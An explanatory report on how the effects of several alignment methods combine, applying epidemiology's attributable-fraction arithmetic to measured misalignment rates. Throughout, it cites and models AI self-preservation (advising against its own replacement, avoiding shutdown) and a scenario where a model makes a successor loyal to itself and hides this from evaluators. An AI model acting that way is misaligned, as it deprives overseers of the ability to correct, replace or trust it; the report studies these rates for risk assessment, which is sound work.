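# How the Effects of Combined Alignment Methods Add Up, and How to Account for Them

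## What is counted when a method is said to reduce misalignment

Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. They first train it to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then train it further on example conversations and judgements of its answers (post-training). Once it is in use, they may add monitors or require human approval for some of its actions. An alignment intervention, or method for short, is anything developers do in training or oversight to make the system less likely to act against their intentions or those of its users.

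Developers usually use several methods against the same unwanted tendency. A risk assessor, who has to judge whether the system is safe enough to use, needs to know how much the methods achieve together, but usually has only separate results for each method. Epidemiologists faced this problem decades ago with diseases that have several causes, and much of the arithmetic comes from them. But the arithmetic requires knowing what each percentage is a percentage of, and with AI systems it is easy to lose track of this.

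### From a disposition to a preventable fraction

A disposition is a model's tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "propensities" in much the same sense, to mean how often and why AI systems use control-undermining abilities against their developers' preferences. A model may be able to resist shutdown but rarely do so, so researchers measure the disposition separately from the ability, as a rate over test episodes. An episode is one run of the model through one test situation, and a case is an episode in which the unwanted behaviour occurs.

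*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) defines self-preservation as an agent's tendency to resist shutdown or modification even when this conflicts with its assigned objective. The paper tests each model on 1,000 generated scenarios about a software upgrade. Each scenario gives benchmark scores for a deployed system and a proposed successor, which is better on average by up to five percentage points. The model answers twice with identical scores, once in the role of the deployed system and once in the role of the successor. The test counts a case of self-preservation only if the model advises against the upgrade as the deployed system but recommends it as the successor. Advising against the upgrade in both roles does not count, because the model may simply be cautious about the cost of switching. Across 23 models, the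 rate of such reversals ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning.

These figures depend on the test and the model's settings as well as on the model itself. The bias was strongest where the successor was less than two points better, as it was in about half of the scenarios, so a test with wider gaps would probably have given lower rates for the same models. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reversed itself in 41.6 percent of scenarios when it reasoned at length before answering and in 85.6 percent when it did not.

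The baseline rate is the rate of the unwanted behaviour without any of the methods under study, and the residual rate is the rate that remains after one or more of them. A method's preventable fraction is the share of baseline cases that it would remove on its own:

preventable fraction = (baseline rate − residual rate) / baseline rate

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave them scenario questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its own successor. It can build in the goals its developers specified, or it can make the successor loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. Other questions cover deception and power seeking, so the test measures more than self-preservation. Models trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned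 action 45 percent of the time. When the researchers added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1 percent of the training text, the rate fell to 9 percent. That is a drop of 36 percentage points and a preventable fraction of 36/45, or 80 percent. The two figures are easy to confuse, and *Alignment Pretraining* calls the 36-point drop a "36% improvement".

The same method can have different preventable fractions. On a separate set of questions, for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent, a fraction of 85 percent. With ordinary post-training and a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rate was 34 percent without the method and 9 percent with it, a fraction of about 74 percent. A baseline without the methods under study may therefore still include other alignment training, and the assessor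 has to know which baseline a published figure used. The fraction can also be negative. When Tice and colleagues deliberately trained another model on added documents about misbehaving AI systems, its rate rose from 45 to 51 percent, a fraction of about −13 percent.

Where graders score answers on a scale, the measured misalignment rate also depends on the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) compares cut-offs from 50 to 90. The absolute rates changed with the cut-off, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) held across models and tasks. This suggests that the direction of an effect is robust to the choice of cut-off, but gives less assurance about the fraction of cases a method removes. For example, a method could reduce the rate from 40 to 20 percent under a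 broad definition of misalignment and from 10 to 2 percent under a narrow one, which would be a 50 percent reduction under the first definition and an 80 percent reduction under the second.

### Where the fraction enters a risk model

A quantitative risk model starts from a described route to harm and estimates how likely and how large the harm is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which maps the causal path from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which puts numbers on each path. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often something sets off the chain of events by the probability that the chain runs to its end and by the harm if it does.

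A disposition most naturally affects how often the chain starts. Suppose a company asks an AI assistant for advice on 1,000 upgrades a year, and the assistant wrongly protects itself in 40 percent of them, which makes 400 triggering events. If one in 100 gets past human reviewers, and each of those costs $50,000, the expected loss is 400 × 0.01 × $50,000, or $200,000 a year. A method with a preventable fraction of 50 percent halves the number of triggering events and therefore the loss. *Belief at Risk* (2026) gives the simplest form of this step, in which residual risk is the original risk times one minus the effectiveness of the controls, so controls with an effectiveness of 0.8 leave 20 percent of the risk.

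The loss halves if the method doesn't change the rest of the chain. But if the remaining cases are the ones reviewers find hardest to spot, and one in 50 now gets through, the loss is back at $200,000.

Murray and colleagues use "baseline risk" differently, to mean the risk without any AI, such as the damage hackers do unaided, and they note that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in that sense. The baseline rate defined above is the rate for an AI system that lacks only the methods under study. Murray and colleagues have also tested their approach in depth only on cyberattacks. They believe it applies to loss of control, but this has not yet been tried.

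Developers' own assessments have a similar structure but fewer numbers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the Risk Report that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in August 2026. Anthropic splits misalignment into types and writes the risk from each as a product of three terms, roughly the chance that the misalignment is present, the expected harm from it, and the chance that nobody mitigates that harm in time. It rates the terms in words such as "low" and "somewhat low". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) likewise rates the overall risk from the model Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. A preventable fraction could be included in the three-term product, but its effect can't be calculated when the terms are rated in words.

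*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies scores for misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring to get an overall score. In contained simulations, this overall score correlated with loss-of-control risk at 0.57. The correlation suggests that the score is useful for ranking systems, but it does not establish that halving the motive score halves the risk.

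### Episodes, training runs and states of the world

A rate of 40 percent can be a share of one trained model's test episodes, of repeated training runs, or of the possible states of the world that an assessor cannot tell apart.

All the rates quoted so far are shares of episodes. They describe a particular trained model, which is what a company needs to know about if it is about to deploy that exact model and the tests resemble the work the model will do.

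A training run is one complete execution of the training process. Some parts of it are random, such as the order of the data and the starting values of some of the model's weights, and a number called the seed fixes them. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce two models, each with its own rate. To predict what a method will do for the next model, an assessor needs to know how the method performs across runs.

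In a drug trial with a thousand patients, each patient is a separate test of the drug. A thousand answers from one model are more like a thousand blood-pressure readings from one patient, which measure that patient's blood pressure very precisely but don't show how the drug would work in anyone else. The evidence for a training method is weaker still, because the models with and without the method usually come from different runs, which is like comparing one patient on the drug with another patient off it.

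Some algebra makes the size of the problem visible. Suppose repeated runs produce models whose rates scatter around an average p with standard deviation τ, and a researcher tests m of these models on n episodes each, with the episodes otherwise independent. The variance of the estimated average is

τ²/m + (p(1 − p) − τ²)/(mn)

Testing each model on more episodes shrinks only the right-hand term. Suppose p is 40 percent and τ is 3 percentage points (an invented figure). Testing one model on 1,000 episodes then gives a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 independent patients. About 210 independent patients would give the same error as the one model. Raising the number of episodes to 100,000 lowers the error only to 3.0 points, while spreading the original 1,000 over ten training runs lowers it to 1.8.

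The evidence on how large τ is in practice comes from neighbouring fields. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a training recipe, changing only the seed, and found that the variation from training was roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a training step that raised the share of stereotyped answers by 1.24 points with one seed, 0.57 with another and 0.66 with a third. The spread between seeds exceeds the smallest of the three effects, and the paper concludes that a single run's value cannot be taken as the effect. Three runs are too few to estimate the scatter well, as the paper acknowledges. Neither experiment measured self-preservation, so τ for that disposition is unknown, but assuming that it is zero seems hard to defend.

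The error bars on the misalignment rates above don't show how much the rates would vary if the models were trained again. Migliarini and colleagues report a standard deviation over repeated answer runs of the same model. They used five runs for open models and three for most of the models they reached through a company's interface. The error bars in Tice and colleagues show variation across eight prompt formats. Computing time is an obvious obstacle to repeating the training, since each training run in Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

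The same average over runs can also result from very different situations. An average rate of 40 percent may mean that every run produces a model that misbehaves in 40 percent of episodes, or that 40 percent of runs produce a model that always misbehaves and the rest produce one that never does. A method that halves the average might halve every model's rate or halve the number of bad models, and anyone about to deploy a single model would want to know which.

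An assessor counts possible states of the world when unsure of a fact that no count of cases has settled. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess for each quantity in the model. A computer then draws many sets of values from the resulting distributions and calculates the risk for each set. If 40 percent of the draws exceed some level of damage, that figure measures the experts' uncertainty. Murray and colleagues describe the randomness as "not run-to-run outcome variability".

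A fraction measured over episodes does not carry over to this kind of uncertainty either. If a method halves self-preservation in tests, the assessor might give even odds to two explanations. Either the training changed how the model decides, and the halving holds in real use, or it changed only how the model answers questions that look like tests, and nothing improves in real use. The expected reduction in real use is 25 percent, although the tests show 50 percent. More episodes of the same kind do not change the odds, because both explanations predict the same answers. Migliarini and colleagues have a related worry that models learn to imitate safe language rather than safe logic, so they looked for reversals instead of asking models about their motives. The assessor's uncertainty about what causes misalignment is also of this kind.

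### Two methods against self-preservation

The following numbers are invented. A developer measures the rate of self-preservation in an AI assistant with neither method A nor method B, with each alone, and with both. The rates are exact averages over many training runs, so differences between them are not due to random seeds.

| Methods applied | Rate of self-preservation | Cases per 1,000 episodes | Cases removed | Share of baseline cases removed |
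|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 400 | – | – |
| A alone | 20% | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| B alone | 16% | 160 | 240 | 60% |
| A and B | 12% | 120 | 280 | 70% |

The preventable fraction is 50 percent for A and 60 percent for B, which sum to 110 percent. The joint fraction, the share of baseline cases that the methods remove together, is 70 percent. Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) shows the same pattern in a public-health example. Among five hypothetical people who died, removing hepatitis C or smoking alone would have cut deaths by 60 percent, and removing both would have cut them by 80 percent.

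The separate measurements in the table are correct. But an assessor who subtracts A's reduction of 200 cases and B's reduction of 240 from the baseline of 400 gets minus 40 cases of self-preservation per 1,000 episodes, while the assistant with both methods in place produces 120.

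## Why attributable fractions can sum to more than 100 percent

The figure of minus 40 comes from subtracting some cases twice. Some episodes that go wrong at baseline come out right with either A or B alone, so they are counted in both A's 200 removed cases and B's 240. Epidemiologists found the same double counting with causes of disease. They also found that misusing a formula can make the percentages add up to too much even when no case has more than one of the causes. An assessor has to be able to recognise this error too.

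### Levin's formula

The population attributable fraction of an exposure, such as smoking, is the share of cases in a population that would not have occurred if nobody had been exposed. Levin introduced the classic formula for it in 1953, according to Columbia University's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*. The formula uses p, the share of the population that is exposed, and RR, the relative risk, which is the risk of disease in exposed people divided by the risk in unexposed people.

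Call the risk without the exposure r. People with the exposure then have a risk of RR × r, and the average risk in the whole population is

p × RR × r + (1 − p) × r = r × [1 + p(RR − 1)]

If nobody had the exposure, everyone's risk would be r. The exposure therefore adds r × p(RR − 1) to the average risk. Dividing this by the average risk cancels r and gives Levin's formula:

population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

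Hanley's *A heuristic approach to the formulas for population attributable fraction* gives the example of a population in which 40 percent of people have an exposure with a relative risk of 1.5. For every 100 cases that would occur anyway, the exposure adds 20. The attributable fraction is therefore 20/120, or one-sixth, which the formula also gives as 0.2/1.2.

The formula attributes the whole difference in risk to the exposure. If smokers drink more than non-smokers, some of the difference is due to alcohol, which epidemiologists call confounding. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, warn that Levin's formula is guaranteed to hold only where there is no confounding. Most studies correct their relative risks for confounding, but using a corrected relative risk in the formula can still give the wrong fraction. Erren and Morfeld cite an analysis that found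 errors in the fraction on the order of 20 percent when researchers did this.

An alignment method fits the formula if its absence counts as the exposure. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, point out that a factor that prevents disease is logically equivalent to a factor whose absence causes it. In the running example, every baseline episode lacks method A, so p is 1 and the formula reduces to (RR − 1)/RR. The rate is 40 percent without A and 20 percent with it, so the relative risk is 2 and the fraction is 0.5. For B, the relative risk is 40/16, or 2.5, and the fraction is 0.6. These match the preventable fractions of 50 and 60 percent, so what epidemiologists know about sums of attributable fractions also applies to preventable fractions.

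### One case with several causes

Attributable fractions can sum to more than 100 percent because one case can have several causes. In Rothman's sufficient-cause model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause (Rothman and Greenland, 2005, *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*). Because the set is minimal, removing any one component stops it from producing the disease. The person then avoids the disease unless another sufficient cause is also present.

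In one of their examples, a head injury damages someone's balance, and years later the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The fall might not have happened if the person had never had the head injury, if the path had been free of ice, if there had been a handrail, or if the person had worn better shoes. Counts of hip fractures due to ice and of hip fractures due to poor balance should both include this one.

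Rothman and Greenland also give invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year. The rate is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for people who only drink, 4 for people who only smoke and 12 for people who do both. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, which is 9 lower, so 75 percent of their cases are attributable to smoking. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, which is 8 lower, so 67 percent are attributable to alcohol. If they had done neither, it would have been 1, which is 11 lower, but the two separate reductions sum to 17. At least six of the twelve cases must therefore have needed both smoking and alcohol, and these count in full towards both percentages.

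The sum has no upper limit. If every case of a disease needed the same ten component causes, each cause would have an attributable fraction of 100 percent, and the fractions would sum to 1,000 percent.

*Why population-attributable fractions can sum to more than one* (Rowe, Powell and Flanders, 2004) also explains such totals by the fact that several risk factors can contribute to the same person's disease. Columbia University notes that there is still some debate about totals above 100 percent when all the fractions come from a single statistical model. Our World in Data, citing Rowe and colleagues, warns against assuming that unknown causes account for whatever the known fractions leave short of 100 percent. For example, if two risk factors have fractions of 50 and 30 percent, the 30 percent may lie entirely within the 50, and removing both factors would then leave half of the disease,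 not 20 percent.

In an unpublished paper in the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40 percent of cancer to exposures at work. Critics used this kind of subtraction to dispute the estimate, arguing that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40 percent was left. The estimate may well have been too high, but Rothman and Greenland call the critics' argument fallacious because it assumes that each cancer has only one cause.

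Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, objects to forcing causes to sum to 100 percent. A prominent example is the table of causes of cancer deaths that Doll and Peto published in 1981. They said that a neat balance sheet was inappropriate where causes interact, but their best estimates summed to 97 percent and many readers took them for shares of a whole. When Peto published the table again in 1985, he added a line giving the total as "200 or more". Krieger also criticises County Health Rankings, an American project that divides the determinants of health into 40 percent social and economic factors, 30 percent behaviour, 20 percent clinical care and 10 percent physical environment.

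The objection is sound, but Krieger overstates it by claiming that the fractions of several contributing causes *must* sum to more than 100 percent. Greenland and Robins say only that they can. If a fifth of cases need both smoking and alcohol and the rest need neither, each fraction is 20 percent and they sum to 40. Krieger's worked figures also contain an error. Krieger's formula multiplies the share of cases that had the exposure by (RR − 1)/RR. With 30 percent of cases exposed and a relative risk of 3, the result is 20 percent, but Krieger gives 80 percent, which is impossible because only 30 percent of cases had the exposure.

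Krieger also criticizes the confusion of explained variation with causation. In 2015, Tomasetti and Vogelstein compared tissues and found a correlation of 0.81 between the number of stem-cell divisions in a tissue and its lifetime cancer risk. They squared this to get 0.65 and concluded that only a third of the variation in risk was due to environment or inheritance. Krieger quotes a thought experiment by Weinberg and Zaykin against this reading. If the whole population were exposed to a new carcinogen that doubled the rate of every cancer, half of all cases would be due to it, yet the correlation would not change. Similarly, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* reports a correlation of 0.57. Its square is 0.32, but this does not mean that the properties in the score cause 32 percent of the risk.

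Assigning each case only one cause makes the shares sum to 100 percent. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* criticises the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates health losses worldwide, for doing this. Listing a single "proximal" cause for each loss makes the causes look independent, as though removing one would reduce the total by exactly the amount attributed to it. A developer who records one root cause for each failure of an AI system would have the same problem, and the shares could badly understate how many failures each fix would prevent.

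### Sorting the cases in the running example

We can sort the baseline cases of self-preservation by which methods prevent them. Assume for the moment that each case the pair prevents would also be prevented by at least one of the methods alone. Both methods together leave 30 percent of the baseline cases, which neither method prevents. A alone leaves 50 percent, and the extra 20 percent are cases that only B prevents. B alone leaves 40 percent, and the extra 10 percent are cases that only A prevents. Either method alone would prevent the remaining 40 percent. The attributable fractions of A and B sum to 110 percent because they count this 40 percent twice, and subtracting it once gives the joint fraction of 70 percent.

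Epidemiologists often describe overlap in terms of causes rather than remedies. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) discusses a definition of synergism between two risk factors as the existence of cases that need both. Suppose that method A removes stories about AI systems resisting shutdown from the training text, and method B stops rewarding the model for sounding indispensable. If a case needs both the stories and the rewards, either method prevents it, so methods overlap where the causes they remove work together.

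The opposite can happen as well. Perhaps the stories alone would have been enough to produce a case, and so would the rewards. Then A fails because the rewards remain, B fails because the stories remain, and only the two together prevent the case. Let s be the share of baseline cases like this. A alone must still prevent 50 percent, B alone 60 percent and the pair 70 percent, so the other groups have to adjust:

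| Which methods prevent the case | Share of baseline cases (%) | If s = 0 | If s = 5 | If s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 10 − s | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Only B | 20 − s | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Either one alone | 40 + s | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Only both together | s | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Neither, even together | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

No group can be smaller than zero, so s lies between 0 and 10 percent. The four observed rates cannot narrow this range, even if the developer measures them exactly, because every value of s within it produces the same rates.

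A forecast of how often the assistant will protect itself does not depend on s, since the rate with both methods is 12 percent in every column. But s matters for understanding what A does. If s is 0, then 10 percent of the baseline cases respond to A and not to B, and it would make sense to study what they have in common. If s is 10 percent, there are no such cases. Adding A to B still removes another 10 percent of baseline cases, but they are cases that neither method removes alone.

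A developer could learn more by running the same scenarios under all four conditions and comparing the results for each scenario. But models often answer the same question differently on different attempts, so a scenario that fails with A and passes with B may have done so by chance.

The sorting also assumes that a method never causes a new failure, whether applied alone or added to the other. Without this assumption, the measured reductions are net of any new failures. A might prevent 240 of the 400 baseline cases and cause 40 new ones among the 600 episodes that previously went well. The failure rate would still be 20 percent and the calculated fraction still 50 percent. But the new cases might arise in different situations, perhaps ones in which a failure does more harm. Adding a method could also cancel another's benefit. Pearce and Greenland discuss a similar definition of antagonism,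 in which one factor can block the effect the other would have alone.

Alignment methods may not meet this condition. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* reports a rise in stereotyped answers. This is a different failure from self-preservation, but it makes it harder to assume that alignment training only removes failures.

### When the formula itself produces the excess

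Erren and Morfeld give an example of two exposures that nobody has together. One affects 20 percent of the population and doubles the risk, and the other affects 30 percent and triples it. Levin's formula gives fractions of 0.167 and 0.375, which sum to 0.542, but the overall fraction for the two exposures is 0.444 (the article prints 0.445). Cases that need both exposures cannot explain the gap, because nobody has both.

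The numbers are easier to follow in a population of 1,000 people. Suppose the risk is 10 percent for people with neither exposure:

| Group | People | Risk | Cases | Cases if nobody had either exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 500 | 10% | 50 | 50 |
| Exposure 1 | 200 | 20% | 40 | 20 |
| Exposure 2 | 300 | 30% | 90 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 180 | 100 |

Removing exposure 1 from this population prevents 20 of the 180 cases, a fraction of 0.111. Removing exposure 2 instead prevents 60, a fraction of 0.333. The two fractions sum to 0.444, which equals the overall fraction.

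Levin's formula goes wrong because it applies the reference risk to everyone without the exposure. The relative risk of 2 for exposure 1 compares people who have it with people who have neither exposure. When the formula uses this figure, it gives the 300 people with exposure 2 the reference risk of 10 percent. The population then has only 120 cases, and exposure 1, which adds 20 of them, gets an attributable fraction of 20/120, or 0.167. For exposure 2, the same mistake gives 60/160, or 0.375.

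Comparing people who have exposure 1 with everyone who doesn't have it doesn't solve the problem. The comparison group then includes the 300 people with exposure 2, so its average risk is 17.5 percent and the relative risk of exposure 1 drops to 1.14. Levin's formula then gives 0.028 for exposure 1 and, by the same method, 0.286 for exposure 2. These figures would be right only if people who lost one exposure sometimes picked up the other. Erren and Morfeld set confounding aside for simplicity, but their example contains it. People without exposure 1 are more likely to have exposure 2, which distorts the comparison.

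The version of the formula that starts from the cases avoids the problem. Of the 180 cases, 40 occurred among people with exposure 1, and half of those are excess, which gives 0.111. Another 90 occurred among people with exposure 2, and two-thirds of those are excess, which gives 0.333. Hanley found the same error in published work on exposures with several levels. In one example, half the population has low exposure, 30 percent moderate and 20 percent high, with relative risks of 1, 1.4 and 1.7. Using Levin's formula once for the moderate level and once for the high level gives a total of 23.0 percent, but the correct figure is 20.6 percent.

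A similar error could arise when a company deploys an AI system in several products. Suppose one product doubles the rate of unwanted behaviour, another triples it, and each session involves only one product. An assessor who put these relative risks into Levin's formula would attribute more failures to the products than they cause. By contrast, the overlap between methods A and B is real, because both fractions use the same 400 baseline cases and come from applying each method to the whole set of episodes.

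### Looking back at causes and ahead at methods

An attributable fraction can be read as the share of a model's misaligned episodes that was due to certain training data, or as the share that a particular method would prevent. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (2007), Levine distinguishes these two readings for disease and finds problems with both.

In the backward question, "due to" can mean two things. Greenland and Robins distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred during the period studied without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a part. In their example, 24 soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear test develop leukaemia within 20 years, when 18 would have been expected to without the exposure. Radiation may have caused six extra cases and none of the other 18. Or it may have brought all 24 cases forward by five years,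 so that six occurred within the 20-year period instead of after it. The excess fraction is 6/24 either way, but the share of cases in which radiation played a part is 6/24 in the first situation and 24/24 in the second. We can't tell from the case counts which situation is the true one.

A similar gap can appear when investigators study why a model misbehaved. Suppose an assistant advises against its own replacement, and evidence shows that a story in its training data influenced the answer. If the model had never seen that story, another might have led it to give the same advice, in which case this failure is not an excess case. Tracing influences on individual answers counts the failures the story contributed to, while retraining the model without the story measures how many fewer failures occur. If the story never prevents a failure, the second number cannot be larger than the first.

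In this report, the attributable fraction counts excess cases, which is the count needed to forecast the number of failures. Greenland and Robins recommend the excess fraction when it only matters whether an event happens by a certain time. When timing also matters, they suggest measuring the delay directly. For example, a method might delay an agent's attempt to avoid shutdown from the first day of a multi-day task to the third, giving its overseers time to notice that something is wrong. The method's preventable fraction over the whole task would be zero, but it could still be valuable.

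A large backward-looking fraction may also be uninformative. Levine points out that being older than 15 could have an attributable fraction of 100 percent for breast cancer, because the category is so broad. Rothman and Greenland argue that every disease is 100 percent environmental and 100 percent genetic, since every case needs some contribution from each. Without training, a language model would give no coherent answers, so one could likewise attribute all of its misaligned answers to its training data, but that would not show which data to change.

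When a case has more than one cause, the facts don't determine how to divide responsibility for it. Greenland and Robins discuss lung cancers that need both asbestos and smoking. If each responsible party paid its attributable fraction of the loss, the victim could receive more than the whole loss. They treat how to divide these cases as a legal decision rather than a scientific one, and note that courts usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay in full. The facts also don't determine how to divide credit for the cases that either A or B would prevent. One convention is to use Shapley shares, which average a method's contribution over the orders in which a developer could add the methods.

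The forward question has a definite answer only for a specific intervention. In Levine's example, a campaign that changed how people eat and exercise would affect mortality differently from liposuction or gene therapy, even if all of them reduced obesity by the same amount, so there is no single number of deaths that "eliminating obesity" would prevent. Similarly, the 80 percent reduction that Tice and colleagues measured is the effect of adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. A developer cannot infer from it what would happen after deleting text about misbehaving AI systems from the web data, or after training the finished model to ignore that text.

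## Predicting a combined effect from separate effects

Suppose the developer has tested methods A and B separately but never together. If neither method reverses the other's effect, the two together remove at least as many cases as B alone. They then remove between 60 and 100 percent of cases, which leaves a self-preservation rate between zero and 16 percent. Epidemiologists who need a single figure usually multiply the fractions of cases that remain after each remedy alone.

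### The product rule

Method A leaves 50 percent of the baseline cases. If B removes 60 percent of these, as it does of all baseline cases, it leaves 40 percent of the 50 percent, or 20 percent. The predicted joint fraction is 80 percent. For methods with preventable fractions f₁, f₂ and so on, the product rule is

joint fraction = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)…

The rule predicts a rate of 8 percent for the assistant with both methods, or 80 cases per 1,000 episodes, but the measured rate is 12 percent, or 120 cases. A leaves 200 cases. The prediction requires B to remove 60 percent of them, or 120, but B removes 40 percent, or 80. The cases left after A are harder for B to remove than the original cases were.

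For causes of disease, the rule follows from Levin's formula under certain conditions. Suppose a share p of the population has an exposure with relative risk R, a share q has another with relative risk S, and people with neither have a risk of r. If the risks multiply, people with both exposures have a risk of r × R × S. If the exposures also occur independently of each other, the average risk in the population is

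r × [1 + p(R − 1)] × [1 + q(S − 1)]

Removing both exposures lowers the average to r, so the share of cases that remains is 1 divided by the product of the two brackets. The reciprocal of the first bracket, 1/[1 + p(R − 1)], is one minus Levin's fraction for the first exposure, and the reciprocal of the second bracket is one minus Levin's fraction for the second. The share that remains after removing both exposures is therefore the product of the shares that remain after removing each one alone.

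*Have We Been Underestimating Modifiable Dementia Risk?* (Welberry, Tisdell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with ten people. Two smoke and five have hearing loss, including one person who has both. Smoking multiplies the risk of dementia by 1.6 and hearing loss by 1.9. If a person with neither has a risk of 1, the person with both has a risk of 3.04 and the ten risks sum to 16.24. They would sum to 10 without the exposures, so the joint fraction is 6.24/16.24, or 38.4 percent. Levin's formula gives 10.7 percent for smoking and 31.0 percent for hearing loss, and the product rule combines these into the same 38.4 percent. If the extra risks added instead of multiplying, the person with both would have a risk of 2.5 and the joint fraction would be 36.3 percent.

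A further condition is that neither cause acts through the other. If smoking raises blood pressure, the cases it causes that way are included in the fractions for both smoking and high blood pressure, so treating the two as separate causes counts those cases twice.

In the running example, the independence condition holds because every baseline episode lacks both methods, so exposure does not vary. The rule then works only if the risks multiply. If they did, the relative risks of 2 for lacking A and 2.5 for lacking B would combine into 5, but the baseline rate of 40 percent is only 3.3 times the 12 percent measured with both methods.

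A group of cases that neither method can remove would be enough to explain the gap. Suppose 100 of the 400 baseline cases are of this kind. A leaves 200 cases in all, so it leaves 100 of the other 300, or one-third. B leaves 160 in all, so it leaves 60 of the 300, or one-fifth. If the product rule holds exactly for these 300, A and B together leave one-fifteenth of them, or 20. Adding the 100 cases that neither method can remove gives 120, the measured number. When applied to all 400 cases, the rule predicts too few remaining cases because it assumes that B can remove 60 percent of the 200 that A leaves, although B cannot remove 100 of them.

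### Communality weights

The Lancet Commission on dementia, a group of experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*, uses a modified product rule. Its latest report, *Dementia prevention, intervention, and care* (Livingston, Huntley and colleagues, 2024), estimates that eliminating 14 risk factors, including hearing loss, high cholesterol, social isolation and air pollution, would prevent 45.3 percent of dementia cases. The fractions for the individual factors add up to 123 percent, and the ordinary product rule would combine them into 73 percent. The Commission gets a lower figure because it shrinks each fraction before multiplying, since people with one risk factor often have others.

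*Variation in Population Attributable Fraction of Dementia* sets out the calculation, which Norton and colleagues introduced in 2014. The researchers first estimate how strongly each pair of risk factors is correlated in a sample of people. They then use principal components analysis to replace the factors with fewer combined scores, called components, that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. They keep every component that captures more variation than a single factor would (an eigenvalue above 1). A factor's communality is the share of its variation that the kept components account for, and its weight is one minus the communality. Finally, they multiply each fraction by its weight and apply the product rule.

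The Commission took its communalities from data on 37,000 participants in a Norwegian health study. Hearing loss, for example, has a communality of 0.609, which gives it a weight of 0.391. Its fraction of 19.1 percent therefore enters the product as 7.5 percent.

Welberry and colleagues object that the correction may go in the wrong direction. If risks multiply, people with several risk factors have especially high risks, so the more the factors cluster in the same people, the more cases there are to prevent. In the example of ten people, if both smokers have hearing loss, the risks sum to 16.78 and the joint fraction rises from 38.4 to 40.4 percent.

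Other researchers expect clustering to have the opposite effect. *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* uses the unweighted product rule and warns that correlated exposures may make the joint fraction too high. The product rule can give a result that is too low or too high, depending on how researchers obtained the relative risks. With correct relative risks of 1.6 and 1.9, it still gives 38.4 percent when both smokers have hearing loss, which is slightly too low. But comparing smokers with non-smokers without adjusting for hearing loss gives a relative risk of 2.27, and comparing people with and without hearing loss without adjusting for smoking gives 2.36. With these relative risks, the product rule gives 52.5 percent, which is much too high. Adjusting the relative risks for confounding corrects this overestimate.

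The weights also depend on how many components are kept. Welberry and colleagues call the rule for this arbitrary, and keeping more components always raises the communalities and lowers the total. With only two factors, the results are absurd. If the correlation between smoking and hearing loss is 0.1, one component passes the cut-off and both weights are 0.45. Their joint fraction then drops from 38 to 18 percent, although the two are almost independent. If the two always occur together, both weights are zero, which implies that removing both factors would prevent nothing.

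Similarly, even if 14 factors were unrelated, small chance correlations in the sample would push about half of the components above the cut-off, and the communalities would average about one-half. The Commission's communalities average 0.54. Replacing all of its weights with one-half gives a total of 47 percent, close to the published 45.3 percent. The dementia risk factors do cluster, but the method would have produced most of the reduction from 73 percent even if they didn't.

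For the 12 risk factors in the Commission's previous report (2020), the weighted rule gives 40 percent, the unweighted rule 69 percent, and adding the extra risks 56 percent. Welberry and colleagues consider 56 percent the more plausible estimate, though it may still be conservative. In *Combined population attributable fractions for dementia are dependent on strong assumptions*, Jones and Dolatshahi (2025) tried five methods on data from 30,097 Canadians and got totals from 43.3 to 78.5 percent. Communality weights gave the lowest total, and multiplying the risks within each person gave the highest. Assuming the risk factors were independent gave 75.9 percent, so clustering raised the total when risks multiplied, as Welberry and colleagues expected. But multiplying also gave some people with many risk factors more than 90 times the reference risk, which Jones and Dolatshahi consider unrealistic.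 They recommend publishing a range and stating the assumption behind each figure.

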